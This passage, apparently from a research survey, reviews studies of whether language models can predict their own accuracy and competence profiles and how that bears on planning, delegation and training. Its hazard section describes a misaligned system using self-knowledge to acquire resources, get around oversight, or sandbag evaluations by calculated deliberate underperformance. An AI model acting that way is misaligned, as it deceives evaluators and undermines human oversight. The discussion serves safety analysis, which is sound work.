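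Models do somewhat better when they can see the questions. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, had 15 models rank groups of four exam questions by how hard they would find each one. The models put roughly 60% to 73% of the pairs in the right order. However, you can often tell from a question's text how hard it is for anyone, and the researchers didn't check whether one model's ranking would have worked equally well for another.

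### Blurred images and crowded scenes

A profile can also cover the conditions of a task. Kim and Moon asked the models how their accuracy would change as images became blurrier, noisier or smaller, or as there were more objects to count.

All 27 open models underestimated how much their accuracy would drop in crowded scenes, and 22 of them predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. For blur, 23 of 25 overestimated the drop, often predicting zero accuracy, although a model that can see nothing will still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Under every condition, the other models' average drop predicted nearly every model's actual drop more accurately than the model's own prediction did. On blur, noise, compression and hidden areas, the predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points less accurate than that average,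 compared with 15 points for the typical open model.

### Isolating what is particular to one model

As with single questions, a model could predict its results fairly well just from what is hard for all models. Kim and Moon found that the kind of task accounted for 44% of the variation in the open models' accuracy, the model's overall level for 36%, and strengths and weaknesses particular to each model for the remaining 20%.

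They used a partial correlation to test whether predictions reflect that last part. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, a fairly typical open model, the first step is to plot its accuracy on each of the 11 kinds against the other models' average and fit a straight line. The line shows how accurate GLM should be on a kind, given the other models' average. For small details in large images, the others average 66% and the line gives about 68%, but GLM gets 76%, 8 points above the line. The second step is to fit a line to GLM's predictions against the same average. For small details, this line gives about 86% and GLM predicted 82%, 4 points below the line. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of 11 differences.

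| Kind of task | Accuracy | Distance from line | Prediction | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small details in large images | 76% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Reading text | 81% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Counting | 77% | +3 | 87% | +1 |
| Spatial relations | 88% | −4 | 80% | −3 |
| Visual maths | 52% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

GLM correctly gave relatively high predictions for text and relatively low ones for visual maths, but it missed its greatest strength. Its partial correlation over all 11 kinds is +0.33. A model scores zero if it gives every kind the same number, or if its predictions follow only the difficulty that all models share.

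The average over the 26 open models was +0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. As a check, Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves, which scored −0.01. The difference between the two scores was just short of statistical significance. With the four other sets of examples, the models' own average fell to between 0.02 and 0.05. The models' statements contain at most very little private information about their profiles.

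A test like this works only if the models have stable profiles and the researchers can measure them. In Kim and Moon's data, model-specific strengths and weaknesses had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, compared with about 1.6 expected by chance from the limited number of questions. Profiles based on fewer informative answers can be mostly noise. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 language models on 1,500 questions from the MMLU exam, in six groups of subjects. Its profiles show how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in each group, rather than how accurate the model is. On average, confidence did this best in applied and professional subjects (an AUROC of 0.75) and worst in formal reasoning and natural science (about 0.66). Accuracy, however, was lowest in applied subjects, so the two kinds of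 profile can differ.

That ordering was reliable for the models as a group, but the profiles of individual models were not. When Cacioli divided the questions at random into two halves, a model's profile on one half typically correlated at only 0.16 with its profile on the other. The main difficulty is that strong models make few mistakes. Half of the combinations of model and subject group contained about 20 wrong answers or fewer, too few to estimate an AUROC precisely. Processing errors can also produce a misleading profile. In the first version of the study, GPT-oss-120B seemed to have unusually uninformative confidence, with an AUROC of 0.53. But the software had entered 50% in the 980 of 1,500 cases where it couldn't find a confidence. Without those entries, the model's AUROC was 0.80.

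### Questions about "you" and about AI in general

If a model's description of itself draws on self-knowledge, it should fit that model better than a description of AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* on nine kinds of behaviour in nine models, three of them run both with and without reasoning. Most of the tests concern conduct, such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and one concerns competence. The researchers measured how often each model did each thing in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. They also asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

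| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

Removing the reference to the model from the question did not make the answers less accurate. When models had seen the exact questions, their answers about themselves fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27). The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35), though this may be partly because averaging removes noise. Frontier models' self-descriptions were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

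Models gave more flattering answers when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower on average, and on the competence test they predicted higher scores for themselves. That fits the overestimates in Kim and Moon's open models.

The competence test asked models to predict their accuracy in each MMLU subject. It is weak evidence about self-knowledge because the models found the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a behaviour that is specific to one model as

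share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If r is 0.72 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For accuracy by subject, the share was about 0.04, so perfect knowledge of a model's own profile would have led to almost the same predictions as knowing only which subjects are hard for models in general. At the other extreme, the share was about 0.97 for whether an airline's customer-service agent breaks company rules.

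The models had more to know about themselves in Kim and Moon's visual tasks, where the part particular to each model made up 20 of the 64 points of variation left after setting aside overall level, or about 31%. Their finding that models barely state this part is therefore much better evidence about whether models know their own competence. Blandfort and Pawar's test does show that models are bad at stating even the shared part. The models' predictions from a description of each subject had a correlation of only 0.06 with their accuracy, while the other models' average accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with it.

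### Learning from past results

People estimate their own abilities better with experience, so Kim and Moon tested whether the models would too. They added 15 questions of the relevant kind to the prompt, along with the model's earlier answers and whether each was right. The average error in predicted accuracy fell from 22 points to 12. When the prompt didn't show which answers were right, the error fell only to 19.

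Repeating the share of right answers in the record would have given an error of 9 points. The models did worse, partly because they adjusted upwards. Even when the prompt stated the number of right answers, 89% of the predictions that differed from it were too high. The models also treated their own record no differently from another model's. When Kim and Moon presented another model's record as the model's own, predictions moved towards it by about 5 points for every 10 points of difference between the records. Blandfort and Pawar similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4, given the other models' past results, predicted their behaviour better than those models did from the same information (0.28 against 0.19). *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models can accurately repeat performance figures they are given but struggle to form trustworthy assessments from experience.

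Chatbots have trouble estimating their score even on a test they have just finished. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), people and chatbots guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches showed, after a practice round of five sketches with the correct answers provided. Each participant estimated their score before the main round and again after it.

| | Average score out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after |
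|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

Gemini got fewer than one sketch right on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right. Its confidence in single guesses still separated right from wrong about as well as people's did, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.79 for people. Gemini's AUROC is imprecise because it rests on only about 28 right guesses out of 600, but it illustrates how a system can have useful confidence in single answers and a very inaccurate estimate of its overall performance.

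Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary of this research, reported that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations after the task. The paper's own results are more mixed. In both of two later trivia experiments, Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated its score more accurately after the task than before it, and a Claude Sonnet model did so in one. People's estimates went from about right to too low in one of those experiments. These chatbots date from 2024 and early 2025, and Kim and Moon's results for newer proprietary models suggest that overestimation is no longer universal.

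A longer-lasting way to supply experience is to train a model on its own results. Kim and Moon trained three open models to predict their own accuracy on narrower kinds of task and under different image conditions, then tested them on kinds left out of the training. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy on these unseen kinds by 13 to 16 points. Afterward, their estimates were within about 2 points of their actual accuracy.

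To test whether the models had learned about themselves, the researchers also trained each one on a different model's results. Each model's estimate of its own ability then shifted to the other model's level. Gemma-4-31B, for example, underestimated itself by 9 points after training on the results of the weaker GLM-4.6V-Flash. A model's estimate therefore depends on whose results it was trained on, and only its own results make that estimate accurate.

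Training helped much less with the profile. For pairs of unseen kinds, the models chose the one they would do better on 48% to 68% of the time, while choosing by the other models' average was right for 94% to 96% of pairs. On the pairs where a model's own order was the reverse of the usual one, the models did about as well as chance. GLM's partial correlation rose from about zero to +0.36, but its own results can't explain the gain, because the correlation rose to +0.40 when GLM was trained on the results of a model that tends to be strong where GLM is weak.

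The models did learn something useful about which kinds of questions they do worse on. A model could use this to hand some questions to a stronger system, starting with the kinds it predicts it will do worst on. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the best order, training raised the three models' average score from 0.10 to 0.59, though most of the gain came from GLM. Training on another model's results raised the score to 0.49, and ranking the kinds by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. The pattern was similar when models had to choose the smallest image that would keep their accuracy within a set limit. A model can learn much of what helps with these decisions from other models' results, because a large part of it is difficulty that all models share.

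Training a model on its own record can also change what the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how much more readily they endorse a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". All four became better at predicting their own tendency. But the training also shifted the tendency, by about 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and 5 in Gemma-4-31B, so a trained model's predictions may partly describe how it behaved before training. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, point out the same problem for competence. Because the same model judges whether it can solve the questions and solves them, training its judgement can change its ability, so they compare its self-assessment with its ability after training.

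The gains were also narrow. Blandfort and Pawar's trained models showed no consistent improvement in predicting their accuracy by subject. A different kind of training taught models to predict features of their own next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 46% to 74%, but its predictions about its general behaviour hardly improved (from 0.18 to 0.19). Although these predictions concern behaviour rather than correctness, the results show that a model can get much better at predicting single responses without learning more about itself in general.

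### Information that appears while answering

Kim and Moon found better evidence of private information when they let the models try some questions first. Each model answered five questions of every kind without being told whether it was right, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each reply. They took the geometric mean over the tokens in a reply, so that a reply wouldn't get a low figure just because it was long. If a model writes 1494 as "14" with probability 0.9 and "94" with probability 0.8, the figure is √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. They then averaged the five figures for each kind of question, which is the aggregation described earlier.

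These averages had a partial correlation of +0.26 (95% interval +0.18 to +0.34) with the models' accuracy, against +0.12 for stated predictions. The correlation was positive for 23 of 26 open models. Using all the questions of each kind raised the overall correlation to +0.36. When another model's probabilities on the same questions were used instead, it was −0.01, so the correlation isn't just a property of the questions. It was also positive for the two proprietary models whose token probabilities are available. For GPT-6 Luna, it was +0.46 with five questions per kind and +0.78 with all of them, against −0.03 for stated predictions. The corresponding figures for GPT-6.1 Terra were +0.16, +0.49 and −0.45.

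The signal is faint with five questions per kind, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in where a model is unusually strong or weak. There is also better evidence that token probabilities contain private information than that they contain more of it than stated predictions do. The interval for stated predictions is wide, and nine of the 26 open models did at least as well with stated predictions. Averaging doesn't guarantee a good profile either. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that better calibrated answers don't necessarily give a better ranking of a model's accuracy across tasks, as with the system that was equally confident about dates and causes. In the same experiments, marking more sample answers reduced the error in estimated accuracy for every model.

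The models expressed little of this information in words. When Kim and Moon asked for a confidence right after each answer, the stated figures had a partial correlation of only +0.13. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B to estimate its accuracy on a kind of task from five of its earlier answers, without being told which were correct. Its estimates showed no private information about kinds of task. They did reflect how image quality affected its own accuracy specifically, but a different model trained to read the same answers did about as well, so Qwen may have been judging the answers as any reader could.

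Before a model answers anything, its activations might contain information about what it is good and bad at that its statements don't reflect. Kim and Moon looked for this information by training probes on three models' activations from just before each model predicted its accuracy. They found no model-specific information about kinds of task. But each probe had only about 23 kinds to learn from, so it could easily have missed a weak signal.

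### Which parts of a competence model do current systems have?

Current models can state their overall level of competence, and graded results can make that estimate accurate. When they describe which kinds of task they are good and bad at, their descriptions reflect a little of the difficulty that all models share and almost nothing particular to themselves. Their token probabilities contain some of the missing information, but only while they are answering, and in these experiments the researchers recorded the probabilities, sorted them by kind of task and averaged them. A competence model has to persist and be available when the system chooses what to do. These studies have not found such a profile inside a model, though the small probing experiment can't rule one out.

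Even with the missing steps added, a system would currently have little to plan with. Kim and Moon used averaged token probabilities to decide which kinds of question a model should hand over first. On the scale from random to best order, this ordering scored 0.11 with five questions per kind and 0.22 with all of them, compared with 0.02 for an ordering based on the model's stated predictions. Ordering by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84, so a planner with a table of other systems' test results would choose far better than one that relied on its own token probabilities.

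## Which of the two does planning need, and when does that become a danger?

A system needs only in-advance confidence to decide whether to take on a single task it has been offered. To plan across tasks that nobody has specified yet, it needs a competence model or something that serves the same purpose. The danger starts with the simpler kind of choice, because a system with bad aims could do more harm just by choosing well among available tasks.

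### Accepting or declining one task

Suppose a client offers a system a contract that pays $1 for success and costs it $1 for failure. If the probability of success is p, the expected profit is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

If success earns $1 and failure costs $1, the expected payoff from accepting a task is positive when the probability of success is above one half, so the system should accept at 51% and decline at 49%. In general, the cut-off is the cost of failure divided by the sum of that cost and the reward, so a failure that costs $9 would raise it to 90%. The system doesn't need to know how good it is at other tasks to make this decision.

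Now suppose contracts keep arriving, and half look easy to the system while half look hard. It can complete 70% of those that look easy and 30% of those that look hard, or 50% overall. The table shows how its profit depends on its estimates.

| Estimates | Estimate if it looks easy | Estimate if it looks hard | Accepts | Average profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 90% | 60% | Everything | $0.00 |
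| Right on average, all the same | 50% | 50% | Makes no difference | $0.00 |
| Calibrated | 70% | 30% | Those that look easy | $0.20 |

The estimates in the top and bottom rows rank the contracts in the same order, with an AUROC of 0.70. The top row earns nothing because its level is 25 points too high, which puts every estimate above the cut-off. The middle row has the right level, but its estimates don't distinguish between contracts. To make money, the system needs some discrimination and a level accurate enough for the cut-off to fall between the good contracts and the bad ones. A perfect forecaster would make $0.50 per offer.

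Discrimination this good also raises profit only when the work is neither too hard nor too easy. If the system can complete less than 30% of the contracts it's offered, even those that look easy lose money on average, and it should decline everything. Above 70%, it should accept everything. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a 2025 post by Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, found the same pattern using language models' estimates on programming tasks. Even with the best cut-off, the estimates beat random choice only in a fairly narrow range of difficulty. If GPT-4.1 had acted on its own estimates, it would have accepted every contract and made nothing. With the best cut-off, it would have made about $0.10 per offer.

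### Nine contracts in a row

The post's three researchers then let models make such choices themselves in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched off extended reasoning because a model that reasons at length could solve a short task before giving its "in-advance" estimate. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Only the Claude models showed a trend towards better estimates.

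In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts one after another. Each accepted contract paid $1 if the model succeeded and cost $1 if it failed. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had passed. It could see its earlier decisions, results and running profit. The researchers used all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so always accepting or always declining would earn nothing on average.

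Only some models learned from the experience. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but about half by the fifth, which is the right share, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a lot, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. No model's average estimate fell as low as 50%, even after repeated failures.

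The models that made more money had barely improved at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Sonnet 3.5 hadn't improved at all. Their profits rose mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. But accepting fewer at random wouldn't have helped, because half of any random selection would still fail. With equal numbers of each kind on offer,

average profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

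A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, while one that accepts 60% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns $0.10 per offer. Sonnet 3.5 could already distinguish the two kinds to some extent at the first contract, but this helped little while it accepted nearly all of them. Seeing its record of wins and losses mostly helped it adjust its overall confidence, which made its existing ability to tell the contracts apart useful.

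Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates. For each amount of profit so far, they looked for the cut-off in a model's estimates that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. A single cut-off explained nearly all of each model's decisions. The cut-offs also measure aversion to loss. If a model accepts only above 70%, its decisions give a lost dollar about 2.3 times the weight of a gained one, since 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 × 2.3. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. This caution partly makes up for overconfidence. For example, a model whose estimates are 20 points too high and whose cut-off is 70% accepts the same contracts as a calibrated model with a cut-off of 50%.

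The researchers conclude that the models decided roughly rationally and lost money because their estimates were too high. That's probably right, but the test was easy. The models gave the estimate and the decision in the same line of text, so they only had to be consistent with a number they had just written. They were also instructed to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, which may explain some of their caution.

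The experiment could not have shown any benefit from a profile. The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, adjusting the set slightly for two models released later. A model's particular strengths and weaknesses therefore did not affect which contracts it could complete. All the profit came from recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general and having a rough idea of the level.

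### Changing course during a long task

For longer work, a system also has to decide whether to continue. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten OpenAI and Claude models to fix 499 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified collection. A model could use its tools up to 70 times on each bug, and after every use it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

Most models' estimates didn't improve as they learned more about the fault. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submitting their work than after their first step. The Sonnet models got better at this at first, then became worse than when they started. They quickly became confident about the faults they would go on to repair, but their confidence about the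 others slowly rose to a similar level. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found something similar with 100 harder software tasks and three newer models. They used one copy of a model to do the work and another to judge its chances of success. Judges that saw only the task and the existing code had AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Judges that also saw the finished repair had 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. Each difference is too small to be reliable on its own, but all three go against the usual finding that models judge better after answering. They suggest that a plausible repair makes the judge more confident and draws its attention away from how difficult the task was.

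They also asked some judges to look for faults in the repair before estimating. This lowered GPT's confidence about equally for good and bad repairs (by 11 and 12 points), so it became less overconfident but no better at telling them apart. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points for bad repairs and 8 for good ones, which is more useful, though again the difference could be due to chance.

Training can improve a system's estimates of its chances during a task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state, at each step of a text game or a simulated shopping trip, how likely it was to reach the goal. The model could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Such a forecast would help a system decide whether to start a job or hand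 it to a person, but would be much less help in deciding whether to abandon an attempt that is going badly.

### What a forecast for one task leaves out

Some plans involve choices that must be made before there is a specific task to assess. A small firm, for example, may want to know whether its system should offer translation, bookkeeping or archival research. The system could invent sample jobs of each kind and average its estimates for them, but if it kept those averages and used them to choose, it would have built a profile of its own competence.

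Dividing a long project raises a different problem, because a single forecast for the whole project doesn't show which steps to hand over. Suppose the work on the merchant family's letters from the first section has ten independent steps that must all succeed. If the system has a 95% chance at each step, its chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it has a 99% chance at nine steps and 66% at reading the old handwriting, the result is also about 60%. In the first case, it makes no difference which step goes to a specialist who succeeds 95% of the time. In the second, giving that specialist the handwriting raises the chance of finishing to 87%.

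A separate forecast for each step would reveal the weak one, so in-advance confidence is enough once somebody has drawn up the steps. But a planner also has to choose between many ways of dividing the work, and a profile of its own competence saves it from assessing every possible step of every plan. Current models are also bad at forecasting their success on tasks that combine skills. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) asked 16 models how likely they were to succeed at tasks that each drew on two subjects. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% of the tasks right.

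Deciding what to learn requires a comparison over time. A system with a 20% chance at some task should probably practise it if the chance was 5% last week, and probably not if it has been stuck at 20% for months. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built a learner that makes this comparison. It practises goals in a small text world, such as growing plants and feeding animals, and most of the goals are impossible. A second part of the system learns from the results to predict the chance of success at any goal. It keeps older versions of itself, and the learner favours goals for which the old and new predictions differ most:

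learning progress = | competence now − competence earlier |

This was the only method that mastered every type of goal without an expert first sorting the goals into groups. On goals the learner had never practised, its estimates of competence were off by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that tracked only practised goals was off by 0.53, largely because it assigned zero competence to new goals. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) similarly lists knowledge of one's strengths and weaknesses among what a system needs to plan its own learning.

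MAGELLAN has a competence model by the definition used here, since its estimates persist and guide its choices. The model is a predictor that gives in-advance confidence for one goal at a time, and the system can apply it to any goal. When a system can freely obtain in-advance confidence across many kinds of task and act on the comparison, it has something close to a profile.

Delegation adds the question of who would do the work better. For one task and one colleague, a system can compare its confidence with the colleague's accuracy, as in Ackerman's Delegate Game. In larger projects, according to *SearchSwarm* (2026), it also has to judge how to define the subtasks, what background to pass on and how to fit the results together. Profiles of each agent's abilities can help. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), three specialised agents with such profiles passed on 218 of 700 tasks, and 83.5% of those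 went to a more accurate agent. Skill at a task doesn't by itself make a system good at delegating it. In *EdgeWise* (2026), a small model that could call on a larger one got better results when it was trained specifically on when to delegate than when it was trained to solve tasks better and shown how to delegate.

### A robot that plans around its limits

Engineers have also built competence models into planners. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that stores how much human involvement each action needs in each situation. There are four levels: a person does the action, the system asks for approval first, the system acts while a person watches, or the system acts alone.

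A simulated delivery robot has to cross a campus with busy roads and doors it may not be able to open. The doors' colours mean different things in different buildings, so the robot has to learn from people's reactions. At first it asks for approval for 46% of its actions. After 150 deliveries along the same route, it does 88% of its actions alone and leaves the other 12% to a person. By then it has received about 275 reactions, all from help that people would have given anyway.

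The robot's model affects its route as well as its requests for help. For example, the robot may go round a car park to avoid a crossing with poor visibility, because it takes into account the burden of human help at the crossing before it gets there. A confidence estimate made only at the kerb would come too late to change the route.

Basich and colleagues define a robot's "competence" as the most efficient level of human involvement, given how people would react. They point out that this doesn't measure the robot's underlying abilities. If its supervisors underrate it, its competence is lower. The robot must also get a person's permission before trying a level of autonomy that it isn't yet allowed.

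### Telling a model its own scores

Wang tested whether it is enough to write a competence model into the prompt, using 597 tasks, each with two parts that needed different skills. The 16 models had already taken a test covering eight subjects, and Wang called a subject weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The main measure was the confident failure rate, the share of weak-subject parts that a model attempted on its own and got wrong.

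| What the model had | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about itself | 0.600 |
| Its own test scores | 0.605 |
| Its scores and instructions on using them | 0.514 |
| A separate program that sent weak-subject work elsewhere | 0.143 |

The scores alone made no difference. Instructions helped somewhat, and the separate program helped a great deal. Wang concludes that models have some knowledge of their weaknesses but don't act on it, and that the remedy is to take the decision away from them.

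The fall to 0.143 is less impressive than it looks, because work that a model declines or passes on doesn't count as a failure. A program that passed on every weak-subject part would score zero even if all those parts were then done wrong. In a further analysis, using profiles to send away 48% of the work brought the rate to zero, while using the models' confidence in single answers to send away the same amount left it at 0.30 to 0.32. But the measure counts only failures in weak subjects, so it favours profiles, which pick out those subjects.

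A fairer comparison includes the results for the parts that the model passed on. The model would have got about 39% of those parts right, while whoever received them got about half right. Overall success rose from 37% to 48%, a much smaller improvement than a 76% reduction in failures suggests.

The result for scores alone is more informative, since the measure allowed models to use their scores to decline more often. It shows that information about competence in a prompt doesn't amount to a competence model unless the system uses it. The result gives less support to Wang's claim that models already know their weaknesses. The paper's main index of that knowledge compares a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers with its accuracy when it answers freely, which is weak evidence of what the model knows about itself. The models may have failed to connect an average score in a subject with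 the specific task they were given.

### The hazard argument

Barkan and colleagues studied these abilities partly because they might make a dangerous system more dangerous. Their reasoning has three premises.

1. An AI system might have aims that its developers and users would reject.
2. Some of the actions that would serve those aims are costly to the system if they fail.
3. A system that can predict which actions will succeed wastes less on failures, and so achieves more with the same abilities.

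If all three premises are true, better self-assessment makes a system with bad aims more harmful. The contracts illustrate the third premise on a small scale. If the $1 payments stood for money or computing power that the system wanted for its own purposes, Sonnet 3.5 would have become better at acquiring resources over the nine contracts. The same reasoning applies to getting around human oversight, where a system that fails once might not be able to try again.

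Deliberately scoring low on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, is another example. A system might do this to seem less capable, perhaps because a high score would bring restrictions. To reach a particular low score, it has to know how well it would do if it tried. Suppose it would get 60% and wants 42%. If it knows this, it can try on 70% of the questions and fail the rest on purpose. If it wrongly believes it would get 90%, it will try on only 47% and score 28%. A score that far below expectations could make evaluators suspicious.

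The companion post simulated this from the models' estimates on the programming tasks, without asking any model to score low. The target was GPT-4.1's score, and every model's simulated score fell well below it and below the real score of the weakest model in the study. Overestimation offers this protection only if the test includes questions that are too hard for the system, because a system that would get everything right can't overestimate itself. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that selective underperformance leaves unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, which gives evaluators another way to detect it.

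The protection also depends on models being overconfident, which may not last. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. In Kim and Moon's more recent visual tests, the strongest proprietary models predicted lower scores than they got. A system that would get 60% but expected 50% would try on 84% of the questions and score 50%, which is above its target but closer to it than 28%.

### The case against keeping systems ignorant

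A system that doesn't know its limits can do harm without bad aims. Kaddour and colleagues' judges gave GPT's finished repairs an average 73% chance of working when 35% worked, and Gemini's an average 77% chance when 22% worked. Across all the models and methods, the judges were confident about 62% of the repairs that failed but doubted only 11% of those that worked. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much, because all three made the same forecast before the work began for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. A company that relied on such forecasts would deploy a lot of broken software.

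Systems also delegate badly. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 11 models pass parts of long tasks to one another. They estimated that ideal delegation would have raised success by 15 to 31 percentage points, though they describe this as an optimistic upper limit. When models could look up profiles of the other models, the share of requests that went to the best one rose from 14% to 30%, but overall success stayed the same. One likely reason is that the models rarely asked for help. Without the profiles, they did so between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task, depending on the type of task, so choosing a better helper could affect only a few results. The profiles described the other models, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do with better information about its own abilities. But a model has to recognise that it needs help before it can benefit from knowing which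 model to ask.

None of this contradicts the three premises. The same arithmetic helps both harmful and useful systems avoid failures, so the two sides disagree mainly about how likely and how harmful bad aims are. Suppose, for illustration, that better self-assessment prevents one unit of harm in each well-meaning system and adds 1,000 units in each badly aimed one. It then does more good than harm as long as fewer than about one system in a thousand has bad aims. Experiments on calibration cannot establish whether the real share is above or below that threshold.

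The second premise is also weaker than it looks. A system that loses nothing by failing can try everything, so self-assessment gives it no advantage. Its failed attempts may also hurt people. Not knowing its own competence makes a system with bad goals safer only where its failures do little damage and alert someone in time to stop it.

### Which premises need a competence model?

The first premise is about aims and the second is about the world, so neither depends on what a system knows about itself. The third does, but the self-knowledge it requires varies with the kind of action.

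| What the system does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Accepts or declines a task it is offered | In-advance confidence, with a suitable cut-off |
| Tries in private, then decides whether to go ahead | After-the-fact confidence |
| Aims for a chosen low score | Its level |
| Picks a field of work, plans a long project or decides what to learn | A profile, or in-advance confidence for many sample tasks |

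Only the bottom two rows of the table involve a competence model, and even there the overall level of competence could be estimated by aggregating confidence in single answers. The experiments on contracts belong in the top row. Withholding a competence profile from Sonnet 3.5 would not have hurt its performance, because each contract was either easy for all the models or hard for all of them. To prevent this kind of selection, a developer would also have to withhold the model's confidence before it attempts a task.

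A model doesn't need to forecast its success if it can first try the task privately and without consequences. For example, it might write a program in its private reasoning, check it, and only then accept the contract. This is why Barkan and colleagues had to switch reasoning off. Confidence in advance matters most when the attempt itself is a large commitment, such as a month of work or a purchase that can't be undone.

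Keeping a model ignorant of its level protects only against a system acting by itself, because a person who wanted to misuse an overconfident model could measure its accuracy and set the cut-off for it. A system acting by itself can also learn its level quickly if it sees its results. Sonnet 3.5, for example, was accepting the right share of contracts by the fifth one. A profile seems harder to acquire. After training on their own graded results, Kim and Moon's models learned their level well but almost nothing about the strengths and weaknesses that set them apart from other models. The hazards in the bottom row are therefore further off than the others, at least for a system that has to discover its own strengths.

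## Does training for honest confidence also teach a model its general competence?

Training for honest confidence probably teaches a model something about its overall level of competence. There is little evidence so far that it teaches a model its particular strengths and weaknesses, but researchers don't appear to have run the experiment that would settle this.

### Targets from the model's own consistency

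One way to train honest confidence is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model further on examples of the output she wants. Each example contains a question, an answer and a target confidence. The hard part is choosing the target, because any one answer is either right or wrong.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) based its confidence targets on how consistently the model answers. The researchers put each question to the model ten times and counted how many answers agreed with the most common one. The target was how often the model was right at that level of agreement. On MMLU-Pro, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might go with an accuracy of 35%, so the target would be about 0.35.

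GPT-4.1-mini had a calibration error of 0.04 to 0.08 when trained on agreement corrected against marked answers, compared with 0.23 to 0.40 when trained on raw agreement. Discrimination was about the same in both cases. Temperature scaling also relies on marked answers, but it applies the correction outside the network, whereas this training makes it part of the model.

The choice of target also affects what a model can learn about its competence. Steyvers and colleagues contrast their method with one that Lin and colleagues published in 2022, which gave every question in a subtask the same target. That method trains a model to state its competence profile, one question at a time. Consistency targets are more specific, but they still describe how the model usually does on a question, so they are close to in-advance confidence.

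### Rewards for honest numbers

The other main method is reinforcement learning. The model produces many responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models usually earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess pays as well as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q as well, and used the reward

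reward = Y − (q − Y)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

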